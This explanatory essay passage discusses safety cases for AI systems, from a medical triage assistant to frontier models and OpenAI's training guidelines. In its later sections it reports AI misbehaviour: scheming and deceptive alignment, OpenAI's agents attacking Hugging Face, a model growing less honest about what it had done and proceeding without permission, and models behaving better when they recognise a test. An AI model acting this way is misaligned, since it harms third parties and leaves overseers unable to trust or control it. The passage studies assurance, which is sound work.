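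One claim in the ethical argument is that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 emergencies the triage company handles in a year involve patients who write little English. If the service met its target of two misses and both were in this group, the top claim would be true, but these patients would face a miss rate of one in 500, compared with an average of one in 10,000. The average alone therefore cannot establish that the risks are distributed fairly.

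Under York's approach, changing the model also counts towards the safety case if engineers can trace the change to a hazard. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Large, sudden changes of dose are dangerous, and the original system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Engineers added a penalty for these changes to the training objective, gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and retrained it. The figure fell to 8%, which is still well above the clinicians' rate, so the hospital would need other controls too.

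The triage company can't rewrite its supplier's training objective. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) discuss this situation, where a closed general-purpose model is put into a safety-critical product. They include clinical conversational assistants among the products already in use. They warn that such models can be too complex for existing assurance methods, which were designed for a specific context. They build on the BIG argument by setting out upstream and downstream considerations for the engineers who integrate the model.

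The triage company's safety case will probably have a gap, because the supplier would have to write the argument about the model's general capabilities and its customers might never see the evidence. Habli and colleagues base their template for this argument on earlier work about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. For each dangerous capability, the argument must show either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls, which may include the model's own trustworthy behaviour, reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

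In a 2025 report quoted by Habli and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also said that safety cases for these models should cover "more than just the technical system". The institute considered it a significant challenge to make a robust safety argument for frontier AI, partly because it is hard to find out everything an evolving model can do.

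### Developers' safety cases

Frontier safety cases come from a different tradition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on somebody else's model, such as the triage company.

Feakins and colleagues (2026) think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. They object that it concentrates on the decision to deploy, when engineers should have been controlling hazards throughout development. In one published argument, they find, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attacks is supported directly with evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. They also question definitions of harm that begin at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which would exclude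 a missed heart attack. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only when the damage is large enough.

Their alternative considers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also discuss a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. The developer would first need to know what the 1% means in use. If the tests were representative and the model did a million tasks, 1% would be 10,000 incidents.

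OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

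Some of the details are close to what safety engineers would want. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone outside the training team must write a dissent looking for flaws in each safety case, and the team must respond. Senior leaders each have a veto, and OpenAI must be ready to pause training if a new finding invalidates the case. The dissent is much like a set of defeaters, but it is less independent than an outside assessor's review because its author and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI.

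In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Feakins and colleagues' criticism supports this doubt, because a list of good practices still needs an argument connecting it to a claim about risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues found roughly the opposite omission in earlier work. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from research to public release.

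### When no outside check can judge the output

In its November account, OpenAI says it won't rely on external controls alone or on the model's good behaviour alone. After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it concluded that isolating highly capable models in a restricted environment is not enough. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important.

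There is a good argument for including the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to try to do. For the aircraft with a limiter, the bound of one stall in 100,000 flights depended on the AI's commands being unrelated to whether the limiter was faulty. That no longer holds if the model looks for faults. If a fault exists, the model may find it and use it on every flight, so the bound can be no lower than the one-in-100 probability that the engineers assign to a fault. To claim the lower bound, an assurer needs evidence that the model won't look for faults.

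That evidence is hard to turn into a bound. Nobody knows how often current methods of inspecting a network miss a bad disposition that developers didn't plant, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow, so monitoring may also become less informative. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before each new level of capability, starting with whether people can still monitor the model. Its leaders also argue that good dispositions aren't sufficient, because even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

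Evidence of this kind is more useful for stopping a release than for justifying one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. According to Mowshowitz, the model had become less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission. OpenAI could act on these problems without knowing how often its tests miss such problems. If the tests had found nothing, it would have needed that figure to judge how much reassurance they gave.

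Dispositions matter less in triage, where an assistant with good dispositions can still mistake a heart attack for indigestion. The company needs evidence of competence, and for the 200 patients in the third row it has only one year's results. If it followed Bloomfield and Rushby strictly, it would have a nurse telephone everyone who didn't report a danger sign. If 100,000 of the year's million patients reported one, nurses would have to make 900,000 calls. At five minutes each, the calls would take 75,000 hours, the full-time work of about 45 nurses. They would be made to find 200 patients, and the assistant already recognises 180 of them.
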